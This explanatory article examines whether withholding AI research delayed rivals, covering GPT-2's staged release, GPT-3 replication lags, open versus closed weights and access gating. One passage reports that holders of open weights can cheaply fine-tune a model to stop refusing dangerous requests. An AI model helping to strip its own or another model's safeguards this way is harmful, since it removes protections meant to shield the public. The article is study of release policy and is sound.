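# Did withholding AI capability research actually slow its spread?

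## What does withholding AI research mean, and how is its effect measured?

Withholding, in AI research, means deliberately not publishing a result, a method, code or a trained model, or limiting who may use them. In 2019 the American developer OpenAI held back the larger versions of a text generator called GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, under *Project Glasswing*. Other groups tend to match a withheld system eventually, and it is fairly easy to establish how long they took. It is harder to establish how much of that time the withholding added, which is the figure that matters to anyone defending the practice on safety grounds.

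Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network, which means running it over enormous quantities of text or other data and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the outputs are good. The amount of calculation this takes, called training compute, is the main part of the cost. It grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of examples the network sees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the finished weights are just a file, and anyone who has it can run, copy and alter the model without paying for the training again.

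### What a developer can hold back

A developer can withhold even the fact that a result exists. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had made the discoveries in "recent months" and told the US government promptly, but waited until December to tell the public.

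A developer can announce a result but withhold the method, meaning the network design, data, training procedure and code. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, gave no details of the model's size, training compute or dataset.

A developer can withhold the weights separately from both. OpenAI's customers could send requests to GPT-5 and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), but they could not download its weights.

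The last thing a developer can withhold is access to the running system. The public could read about Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic offered it as a "gated research preview" only to launch partners such as Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that look after critical software.

A developer can publish its research and still withhold the model. Google published a paper explaining how it had built Flamingo, a model that answers questions about images, but let nobody outside the company use it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) treats release as a scale with six levels: fully closed, staged (released in steps over time, usually weaker versions first), hosted, available to other programs through a cloud service, downloadable, and fully open. Most of the argument, however, is about whether to make models downloadable. An open-weight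 model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all. Developers of open-weight models may still withhold other parts of their work. Meta, for example, has released the weights of its Llama models but not the code it used to train them.

Downloading matters so much because nobody can undo it. The host of a closed model can watch how people use it, refuse requests, install a fix for everyone at once, or switch the model off. Anthropic has switched one off. Notices on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page record that an earlier model, Mythos 5, became unavailable to customers and that the company later restored it for a set of US organisations, after the US government had approved. None of this is possible with a published file. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete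 their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes is a real obstacle for casual users, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

A developer also loses control of a model's safeguards once it publishes the weights, because someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues did this to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of compute. A developer can therefore publish withheld weights later but cannot take back published ones, which is a good part of the case for waiting.

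### Replication and matching

Outsiders can reach a withheld capability through replication or matching. Replication means rebuilding a particular system or result from what is known about it. One example is OPT-175B, a 2022 model that Meta built to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3. Matching means reaching the same level of capability by any method, without having to copy how the original works internally. For example, in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's closed model o1 on a number of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models).

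Replicating a method relies heavily on published detail, so secrecy about the method greatly hinders it. A group that only wants to match the capability can develop its own method, and may have made substantial progress before the announcement. Misuse requires only a matching capability, since a criminal does not care whose design the tool follows.

But it is harder to say when a rival model has matched the original, because it may equal the original on one test and fall well short on another. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, therefore uses the date when a given actor first has an "adequate" substitute for a specified capability. By that standard, a model can adequately replace the original at discovering software vulnerabilities but not at breaking into a network unaided, so any claim that somebody "caught up" needs to name the task.

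### Three clocks

All the lags measured in the following sections start from the first public announcement, but they end at different events. People who disagree about whether withholding "worked" are often using different end points.

The second-developer clock measures how long one organisation alone decided who could use a capability. It stops when another developer has the capability. After that, the first developer's restraint protects people only if the second developer is equally restrained.

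The download clock runs until anyone can download a model with the capability. After that, no company can monitor users, turn them away or withdraw the model, so this clock measures how long any kind of gatekeeping could last.

The hardware clock measures the time until such a model runs on ordinary hardware. It helps show when a person with little money could use the capability at home, without a cloud company watching. This can be much later than when the model can be downloaded. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in two sizes in August 2025. Commey notes that the larger runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, which is data-centre equipment, while the smaller fits in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Much bigger open-weight models need far more memory than either. For a compute-heavy release such as Kimi K3, Commey counts access as effective only once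 the user has the hardware as well as the model file. People can run such models sooner by renting machines by the hour, if they are willing to pay and to leave a record with the rental company.

The clocks need not stop in this order. If the second developer publishes its weights, the second-developer clock and the download clock stop on the same day. The developer that withheld its weights may also release them before anyone else has matched its model.

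The announcement is a usable starting point because its date is public, but the developer may have had the capability for months by then, and so may a rival that said nothing. The cryptography findings raise this problem because Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and their statement leaves open whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, a second developer already had the capability before the announcement. The same could be true of a third group that has kept its own findings secret.

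### Observed lag and the delay that withholding causes

Each of these clocks measures an observed lag, the time from the first announcement of a capability until another group has it. The whole lag can be attributed to withholding only if the other group could have had the capability on day one had the developer published. This is never true of a group that must train its own model, because training takes time.

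Take an invented case. A developer announces a new system and keeps the method secret, and ten months later a rival has one just as good. Suppose that with full publication the rival would still have needed seven months to obtain chips, prepare data, train the model and repair whatever went wrong on the way. Then

delay caused by withholding = observed lag − lag with full publication = 10 − 7 = 3 months.

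The developer's secrecy delayed the rival by three months. The rival would have needed the other seven months anyway because of the ordinary difficulty of the work.

The ten is on record, but the seven describes events that never happened and has to be estimated, for instance from how long the rival's engineers spent working out things the developer already knew. The estimate can be wrong in either direction. A capability may stay with one developer for two years because nobody else can afford the training compute, and secrecy may then have caused none of the lag.

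The delay caused by withholding also depends on what the developer withheld. In the invented case it was the method, and a rival who reads a published method must still train a model. If the developer had instead withheld finished weights, posting them online would have stopped the download clock at once, so the entire lag on that clock would count as delay caused by withholding. For the same system, the measured delay can therefore be small if the method was withheld and large if the weights were.

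Rivals usually have more than one way to acquire a withheld capability. Commey lists independent development, theft, leaks, access bought through intermediaries, releases by competitors, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The rival has the capability as soon as any one of these routes succeeds. For simplicity, Commey assumes that the routes are independent and that each has a constant chance of success per unit of time. The expected wait is then one divided by the sum of these chances.

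The ten-month example can be reworked in these terms, again with made-up figures. Working alone without the secret method, the rival would need 15 months on average, and the average wait for some competitor to release an equivalent model is 30 months. The monthly chances are 1/15 and 1/30, which add up to 1/10, so the expected wait is ten months. If the developer published its method and this cut the rival's own development time to a little over nine months, the expected wait would fall to seven. Publication would save the rival's engineers nearly six months of work, but withholding delays the rival by only three, because in some cases a competitor's release would have ended the wait first.

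Real routes are not independent. A shortage of chips slows all of them together, and one published insight can speed up several. The figures are also averages, whereas a historical case is a single outcome that may have been lucky or unlucky. Still, the arithmetic explains why keeping a result secret can delay a crowded field surprisingly little, even when the result is expensive to rediscover. It also means that the delay from a given act of withholding varies between groups. A well-funded laboratory with several routes open to it may lose a few weeks, while a university group with none may lose years.

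### Why developers withhold

Developers cite misuse as a reason for withholding research, but they have at least two others, one commercial and one legal. They can profit from a method that rivals don't know, or from a model that customers can use only through a paid service. On the legal side, a company that lists its training data gives copyright holders evidence they could use to sue, and governments may help decide who gets a model, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.

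These motives are very hard to tell apart from outside because they all lead to withholding. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cited two of them together, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. The same company, or the same person, can also both sincerely fear misuse and want to stay ahead.

The motive for withholding research doesn't change how long the delay lasts, but it matters when deciding what caused the delay. If a company would have kept its method secret for commercial reasons anyway, its worries about misuse, however genuine, added nothing to the delay.

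In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues observed that the norm in AI research at the time was to publish nearly everything, and that researchers who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property, for example to avoid being beaten to a follow-up result. They asked whether researchers should sometimes "abstain from or merely delay publishing" findings for security reasons, as computer security specialists do when they keep a flaw quiet until the software's maker has had a chance to fix it.

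Brundage and colleagues proposed several arrangements for study but endorsed none outright. Researchers in sensitive areas might assess the risks of a result before publishing it. A central provider might let customers use a capability without giving them the technical details, although Brundage and colleagues questioned how long that could last as computing power became cheaper and more people could build their own. Trusted organisations might share some results only among themselves. Brundage and colleagues also asked anyone who adopted such practices to state their reasons publicly, and warned against citing misuse as an excuse when the real concern was competition.

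*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argued that efforts relying solely on limiting the spread of code were "unlikely to succeed fully", because some researchers would not comply and well-resourced adversaries could use espionage. It considered the prospects better against less capable actors, provided that developers combined responsible disclosure with more secure systems and better-informed policymakers. Three of the report's 26 authors worked at OpenAI, which tried delayed publication with GPT-2 a year later.

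## Did the staged release of GPT-2 delay anyone?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019. The company's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the full model had 1.5 billion weights and could produce a page or more of coherent prose, though it often needed a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's researchers worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and phishing messages, so the company published a technical paper and the smallest version, about 8% of the full size, and withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

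OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that some outsiders could reproduce GPT-2. They hoped the staged release would initially limit how many organisations could do so and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

### The sequence of releases

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a staged release. It published a version with 345 million weights that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after announcing GPT-2. From May it also shared the unreleased versions with selected partners.

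By then other groups were building their own. In late May, roughly 100 days after the announcement, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model that writes news articles. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) reported that Grover used GPT-2's architecture (its network design) and that its largest version, like GPT-2's, had 1.5 billion weights. Training it took two weeks and cost $25,000, and collecting the articles cost another $10,000. The team also tested the kind of misuse OpenAI feared by having Grover rewrite articles from propaganda websites. Human raters scored the rewritten articles 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, against 2.19 for the originals. The team posted the smaller versions for anyone to download, but gave the largest only to researchers who applied.

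In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a copy of the full GPT-2. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) estimates that the work took about 200 hours and €600–800. The cost was that low because Google lent the processors for free. Leahy planned to post the weights on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not change Leahy's mind, but Leahy dropped the plan after a later conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Leahy came to think that somebody would one day build a truly dangerous system, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then.

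The copy was poor. In an *Addendum* (2019), Leahy compared the two models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better). On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and the copy 109.47. Leahy doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. The decision not to release it is evidence that a would-be replicator could be persuaded to withhold a model, but the model withheld was not a real equivalent of GPT-2.

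NVIDIA trained a model much larger than GPT-2, with 8.3 billion weights, on 512 graphics processors. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia claims new breakthroughs in real-time conversational AI* (2019) covered the announcement on 13 August. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM*, with results updated that September, reports that the model reached a perplexity of 10.81 on a set of Wikipedia articles for which OpenAI had reported 17.48. NVIDIA published the code but not the weights.

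Later in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, worked with two colleagues there to release the first downloadable model of GPT-2's full size. They had no previous experience in language modelling. OpenAI had described its training data as the pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma" (net upvotes). *OpenGPT-2* explains how the team rebuilt this collection from a public archive of Reddit posts. They extracted the text of the linked pages, kept what was in English, and removed near-duplicates, very short documents and Wikipedia, which many tests draw on. Then they altered Grover's published training code to match GPT-2's training objective and left its settings mostly unchanged. They estimated that the computing was worth about $50,000, but Google provided it.

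Gokaslan and colleagues reported that their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. This is good evidence that it predicted text about as well, but they did not compare the two models using human readers, so we can only presume that it was as good at fooling people. Their model had the same design and size as GPT-2 and was trained on a close imitation of the same data, so it would be surprising if its text read very differently.

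Two more full-size models followed in September. On the 11th, the software company Salesforce released all the weights of CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model that lets users choose the style or subject of its text. On the 17th, the Grover team stopped requiring an application to download its largest version.

| Model | Weights | Days until it existed | Days until anyone could download it |
|---|---|---|---|
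| GPT-2 (full) | 1.5 billion | 0 | 264 |
| Grover (largest) | 1.5 billion | about 100 | 215 |
| Leahy's copy | 1.5 billion | 107 to 136 | withheld |
| NVIDIA's model | 8.3 billion | 180 | code only |
| OpenGPT-2 | 1.5 billion | at most 196 | at most 196 |
| CTRL | 1.63 billion | 209 | 209 |

*All days count from 14 February 2019. The figure for OpenGPT-2 runs to 29 August, when the press was already quoting Cohen about it.*

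### How much of the lag did withholding cause?

Grover matched GPT-2 at writing news about 100 days after GPT-2 was announced, and NVIDIA's model matched it at predicting general text within 180 days. Other developers may have done so sooner, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it did not name them or say when they had succeeded.

OpenGPT-2 ended the wait for a downloadable model after at most 196 days. It also ended the wait for people who lacked the hardware to run one, because the Brown team set it up on Google Colab, a service that runs programs on Google's machines from a web browser.

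OpenAI had already finished training GPT-2 by February, so withholding the weights caused the entire delay, up to six and a half months, for anyone who could download a model but not train one.

That applies only to the full model, and this person could use the smaller versions in the meantime. OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions. OpenAI reported in November that the version released in May scored 6.07 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Anyone who wanted to produce plausible fake news therefore had most of what GPT-2 could offer by August. For at least the last 68 days of the staged release, a near-equivalent of the full model was free to download. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of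 a complete staged release.

Groups that could train their own model lost much less time. Grover's training data included articles from March 2019, so the final training run can hardly have begun before day 45, and the paper was out about eight weeks after that. Training took two of those weeks, and the team would have had to collect news articles regardless of what OpenAI published. Having OpenAI's training code on day one might have saved them a few weeks. This is a guess, but a saving of several months seems unlikely.

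Outsiders could move this fast because OpenAI had kept back less than it seemed. Its paper described the architecture, an enlarged version of its earlier model GPT. The small model came with working code, and the Brown team reused the part that splits text into units for the network. Anyone could follow OpenAI's method for building the dataset. Outsiders could also rent Google's specialised AI processors, at 30 cents per core per hour according to Zellers and colleagues.

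Outsiders lacked the weights, the dataset itself and many small details of training. Leahy had to guess how OpenAI had adjusted the learning rate (how far each training step changes the weights) and how it had joined documents together. Leahy also used a different training algorithm because OpenAI's needed too much memory. The copy was far worse than the original, even though Leahy's hardware was at least as powerful as OpenAI's. Leahy blamed the training set-up and thought the faults would be easy to fix, but also admitted to rookie mistakes in evaluation, so some of the trouble came from inexperience rather than OpenAI's secrecy.

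The Brown students were new to language models too, and they succeeded, probably because Grover's code and settings were public by the time they needed them. If so, withholding OpenAI's training code delayed outsiders only until another group published working code. Withholding the full model may even have encouraged the two students to spend a summer rebuilding it, since Gokaslan and colleagues gave its absence as their reason for doing so.

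### Was coordination possible, or was withholding futile?

OpenAI concluded in August that coordination between developers was "difficult, but possible". Its main evidence was that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, although several organisations had the means. The software company Hugging Face and the Grover team had also adopted staged releases. AI21 Labs, a startup, had published only a 345-million-weight version of its text generator, and pointed out that this was the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

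The dates partly support this. A full-size model existed outside OpenAI from late May, but nobody could download one until late August. During those three months, the Grover team had the weights and chose to screen the people who asked for them, so the difficulty of training was no longer the obstacle. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers wrote that OpenAI's experiment had partly inspired this arrangement, and that the team had shared the largest model with more than 30 research groups by July. So perhaps half of the lag before anyone could download a full-size model came from restraint by people outside OpenAI.

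But an arrangement like this lasts only until one group decides to publish. Two students who disagreed with withholding posted their full-size model later in the same month that OpenAI said none was public. After that, the other groups had little reason to hold out. In the notes to the *Grover* code, the team explained that several other large models were now public, so it saw little harm in releasing its own.

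Salesforce rejected staged release on principle. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) argued in *CTRL* that self-imposed moratoriums had a poor record of governing technologies with many uses. They published everything, after asking experts at the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body, to review the release and working through possible misuses themselves. They attached a code of conduct that they admitted had no legal force.

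Critics objected to OpenAI's decision from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published on the site of the teaching group fast.ai one day after the announcement, made a case for release, though its author did not claim to know the right answer. An essay in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that researchers had to account for the misuse of released models.

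By late August, critics were making two complaints, both reported in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought the staged release had not been particularly useful because the work was "very easily replicable", although it might set a useful precedent. Cohen thought withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

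Huyen's point holds for anyone with money and some skill. Zellers likewise argued in July that a serious adversary could afford far more than the $35,000 that Grover cost, and would probably train something bigger instead of using a research prototype. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the Brown project as proof that a capable bad actor could have done the same. OpenAI conceded in November that motivated actors could replicate language models without any release. But "easily" is too strong for everyone else. Leahy failed on the first attempt despite having free hardware, two months and a published paper. A spammer with no machine-learning background would have had to wait for someone else to post the weights.

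Cohen's complaint is harder to settle. The best evidence for it comes from Zellers and colleagues, who tested how well models of different sizes could detect articles written by the largest Grover. A detector built from the largest Grover was right 92% of the time, while one built from a version about the size of OpenAI's May release was right 80% of the time, so defenders who had only the smaller model were at a real disadvantage. But they could do a good deal without the weights. In May OpenAI published about 250,000 samples of text from each version of GPT-2, including the full one. OpenAI trained a different, smaller network on such samples, and the resulting detector, released in November, caught about 95% of the full model's output. Some defenders also had access to full-size models through OpenAI's partnerships or Grover's application form. Withholding probably slowed outside detection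 research somewhat, but this evidence doesn't show that it slowed defenders more than replicators.

Nobody can show that the delay prevented any harm. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, even though the smaller versions had been public for months, though it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. One explanation is that the text was not yet good enough for criminals to bother using it. Zellers thought that neither GPT-2 nor Grover could write news as well as a human, and that a propagandist would still need a lot of human labour to keep the output on message.

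Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release as practice. He told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them where none existed. GPT-2 was an easy case, since its capability was modest and a small team could rebuild it with about $50,000 of computing. That cost later fell, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, estimated that training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost around $20.

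## How long did it take others to match GPT-3, and why?

OpenAI announced GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on 28 May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. OpenAI described the network and its training in a paper, but this time it released no version of the model for download, and it withheld the training code. As VentureBeat reported, OpenAI also withheld the training dataset, sold access to the model through an online service, and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence.

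The most detailed account of how long others took to match GPT-3 is Ben Cottier's 2022 series of case studies for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Cottier estimated that another developer had a better model than GPT-3 after seven months, and that outsiders could first download one as good as GPT-3 after 23 months. He attributed most of the wait to the cost of training compute.

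### How Cottier chose the models

Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used its whole network on every input, and took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations to train on a suitable amount of data. That threshold is roughly a third of the 3.1 × 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3. Training compute is only a rough guide to capability because a team can waste it, so Cottier also compared benchmark scores where developers had published them.

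Cottier searched a public database of machine-learning systems and added models that other people told him about. He also asked Connor Leahy about attempts to copy GPT-3. Leahy had decided against releasing a copy of GPT-2 in 2019 and had since co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build a public GPT-3. By September 2022, Cottier had found 13 models above the threshold. He studied nine models closely, including GPT-3. Two of the nine fell below the threshold, but he kept them because they looked like failed attempts to copy GPT-3.

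The study took about 500 hours. Cottier worked mainly from the developers' papers and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Many of his figures are still guesses. He gives most of them a 90% range, meaning he thought it 90% likely to contain the true value. These ranges are based on his own judgment rather than a statistical sample.

### When did other developers catch up?

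DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, finished training Gopher in December 2020. The model had 280 billion weights and used nearly twice GPT-3's training compute. DeepMind reported that Gopher beat the best earlier results, including GPT-3's, on 81% of the tasks it could compare.

DeepMind overtook OpenAI after seven months, but it did not announce its model, Gopher, until December 2021, so the public did not know for another year. The South Korean internet company Naver announced the first public rival, a Korean-language model called HyperCLOVA, in May 2021. Cottier gave HyperCLOVA only even odds of being as powerful as GPT-3.

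| Model | Developer | Finished training | Announced | Compared with GPT-3 | Who could download it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | better | nobody outside |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | about May 2021 | May 2021 | possibly as good | nobody outside |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | about June 2021 | August 2021 | similar | nobody outside |
| PaLM | Google | about November 2021 | April 2022 | better | nobody outside |
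| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | February 2022 | worse | anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | similar, later judged worse | approved researchers |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | July 2022 | similar, later judged worse | anyone |

*The training dates and comparisons are Cottier's. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020.*

The 23-month figure refers to Meta's OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3 with the same number of weights. But Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. Cottier guessed that hundreds to thousands of people could qualify. Two months after OPT-175B, BigScience, an open collaboration started by Hugging Face, released BLOOM for anyone to download. If we count only models available without an application, the delay was over 25 months.

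It is also doubtful that OPT-175B or BLOOM was as good as GPT-3. Cottier counted a copy as successful if it had the same design and scored within 2% of the original. OPT-175B only just qualified, with accuracy about 2% lower on average over 14 benchmarks. He later noted that both models were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall, and wrote in a forum discussion that he probably would no longer class OPT-175B as a successful replication. The GPT-3 scores used in the comparison also seem to come mostly from OpenAI's original paper, and OpenAI had since updated the version it sold. In November 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3 was announced, Cottier was 90% confident that the public could not yet download any model uncontroversially better than GPT-3. So 23 months is best read as a minimum.

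The same wait for GPT-2 was at most 196 days. These lags date from the early 2020s, and downloadable models have since followed closed ones much more quickly.

### What held other developers back?

Cottier ranked the shortage of compute first. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million (90% range $5–33 million), and that experiments and failed runs brought OpenAI's total compute bill to $49 million ($15–130 million). The developers who later built GPT-3-like models all needed roughly $1–10 million for compute. He estimated that compute made up 87% (64–98%) of an average project's combined spending on compute and salaries.

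This kept most groups out. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with one. BigScience could train BLOOM because French research agencies gave it about €3 million worth of time on a state supercomputer. A Chinese team led by researchers at Huawei and several partner institutions built PanGu-alpha. It had 207 billion weights, more than GPT-3, but the team used only about a sixth as much compute to train it, and Cottier judged it clearly weaker than GPT-3.

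Training also became cheaper between 2020 and 2022. Cottier estimated that the final training run of OPT-175B cost $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million), a seventh as much as GPT-3's, and that Meta's total compute cost was $6 million ($4–10 million). Training cost less mainly because NVIDIA's newer chips could be up to six times as efficient for this work. A group that could not afford to train a model like GPT-3 in 2020 might therefore have been able to in 2022 without learning any of OpenAI's secrets.

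The next obstacle was the need for skilled staff. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the best graphics processor of the time had 80 gigabytes of memory, so engineers had to divide the network among many processors. They also had to keep all the processors busy and work out why training runs failed. Cottier estimated that a team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with a billion weights or more.

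Money could replace some of this skill, because a richer team can afford failed runs and inefficient code. Cottier estimated that only the best three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by 2022 with a compute budget of about $2 million ($0.5–5 million), but that four people with two years of experience between them could have done it with about $10 million ($3–30 million).

Cottier ranked missing information last. OpenAI had published GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates to its weights). Developers usually find good values by training many smaller models and comparing the results. Cottier estimated that this search would take 16% of the compute needed for a new GPT-3-like model. He halved that figure because a team could start from the published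 settings of similar models, and concluded that full disclosure of the hyperparameters saved a replicator 8% of total compute (1–20%). For a project like Meta's, this came to about $440,000 ($68,000–$1.6 million).

EleutherAI used OpenAI's published settings to train GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion weights. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, explained that a full search for the best settings wasn't feasible at that size. They chose a learning rate between those OpenAI had used for models of 13 billion and 175 billion weights, and copied the batch size of the larger model. Cottier estimated the time saved at two weeks (zero to six weeks) in the detailed analysis, but at one month (zero to three months) in the study's summary. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, but both are small compared with a lag of 23 months.

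He also estimated how long OpenAI's secrecy delayed the two groups that tried to copy GPT-3. By his estimates, the lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI by two months (one to six months) and Meta, which had more engineers, by two weeks (one to six weeks). The lack of a large enough dataset, and of code for preparing one, delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks (one to ten weeks). Even if none of this work overlapped, his central estimates add up to only about three months for EleutherAI, a group of volunteers.

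Publishing the weights would have made far more difference. As with GPT-2, withholding them caused the entire lag for people who could run the model but not train one. The lag lasted years this time because, unlike with GPT-2, a pair of students could not train a replacement on borrowed processors.

OpenAI's silence about its code mattered less over time because other developers published their own. NVIDIA had already released the code for its 8.3-billion-weight model in 2019. In April 2021, a paper connected with the same project explained how to combine several ways of splitting a model across thousands of processors. EleutherAI, Meta, AI21 Labs and BigScience all built on NVIDIA's code. Meta also trained OPT-175B partly on the Pile, a dataset that EleutherAI had assembled because OpenAI would not release its own. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which other groups publish tools,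 data and smaller models until little of what the first developer withheld is still unavailable. He concluded that limiting a model's spread would require developers to hold back all these materials as well as the weights, which no developer can make the others do.

### Why didn't EleutherAI build a full-size copy?

EleutherAI is a useful test of Cottier's ranking because it wanted to replicate GPT-3 but had very little money. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, recall that the group formed in July 2020 to make a public replica, and that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Google lent the group processors for free, but these were not enough for a model of GPT-3's size. In January 2021, EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, would supply graphics processors for free. In return, EleutherAI would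 publicly thank CoreWeave, work on a version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights.

In a July 2021 retrospective, EleutherAI (2021) reported that its code could scale to 175 billion weights and beyond, but that a global chip shortage had left it waiting for processors. According to a later EleutherAI history, when CoreWeave's new machines were nearly ready, engineers needed two weeks to get acceptable performance from them, and the training run then crashed more than once because people forgot to clear the storage. The run was under way by mid-November and ended in late January 2022. It used 96 processors and produced a model with about a ninth of GPT-3's weights.

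Some EleutherAI members have since said that they could have built a full-size replica and chose not to. If so, Cottier's study overstates how much a lack of compute held the group back, and part of the 23 months reflects a lack of interest. EleutherAI's 2021 retrospective fits his explanation better, because the group wrote it while still hoping to scale up. Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that the team could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more processors. Black later put the chance that the team had the necessary skill at 40–50%, and Cottier suspected even this was too high.

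Both accounts may be partly true. A group that expects to wait another year for chips may reasonably decide to train something smaller. EleutherAI also relied on volunteers, and Phang and colleagues admit that people lost interest or delivered their work late.

The order of events casts doubt on one of Cottier's estimates. He thought GPT-NeoX-20B would have arrived two months earlier if OpenAI had published its training code. But EleutherAI said its own code was ready in July 2021, before its hardware was. With OpenAI's code, the group might have finished programming sooner and then waited longer for the processors.

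### Did announcing GPT-3 speed up its rivals?

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data for a model like GPT-3, but Cottier thinks they were not convinced that it was worth building. OpenAI had shown in January 2020 that language models improve predictably as developers add weights, data and compute, and GPT-3 showed how useful such a model could be. Anyone could learn this from the GPT-3 paper, so withholding the code and weights did little to slow the richest competitors.

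OpenAI had tried to avoid attracting attention to GPT-3. Its researchers wrote the paper to avoid hype, discussed the model's weaknesses, and published it without the blog post that usually accompanied a major result. For about six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. Then, in July 2020, early users of OpenAI's online service, which kept the model's weights secret, publicized what the model could do by posting demonstrations on Twitter. Toby Shevlane, who studied the release for a doctoral thesis, found that tweets about GPT-3 rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours in just over a week. The most popular ones showed it writing working software.

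Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the work of DeepMind and Google on large language models by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18. He began by asking when the field would otherwise have expected such a model. Extending the average trend in training compute gave June 2022, 25 months after the real announcement. Extending the upper edge of the trend, where the most ambitious projects lay, gave July 2020, only two months after it. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had moved other developers forward by about a year. Cottier gave these three answers weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

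0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

He then lowered the figure to six, partly because interest in language models had been growing at the big laboratories since 2018. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had also told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, gave him some contrary evidence. Irving said that DeepMind had started scaling up its models before the announcement, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

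This calculation is fragile. The first two answers come from the same data and are almost two years apart, so the result depends heavily on weights that Cottier chose by intuition. He knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google were planning in early 2020, and he couldn't tell whether the push came from the paper, the later publicity or inside information. Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, and researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them whether or not their old employer publishes it. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because three people who had worked on such models gave Cottier some reason to think that GPT-3 changed priorities elsewhere, or at least that Google could have built a similar model earlier but had not made it a priority.

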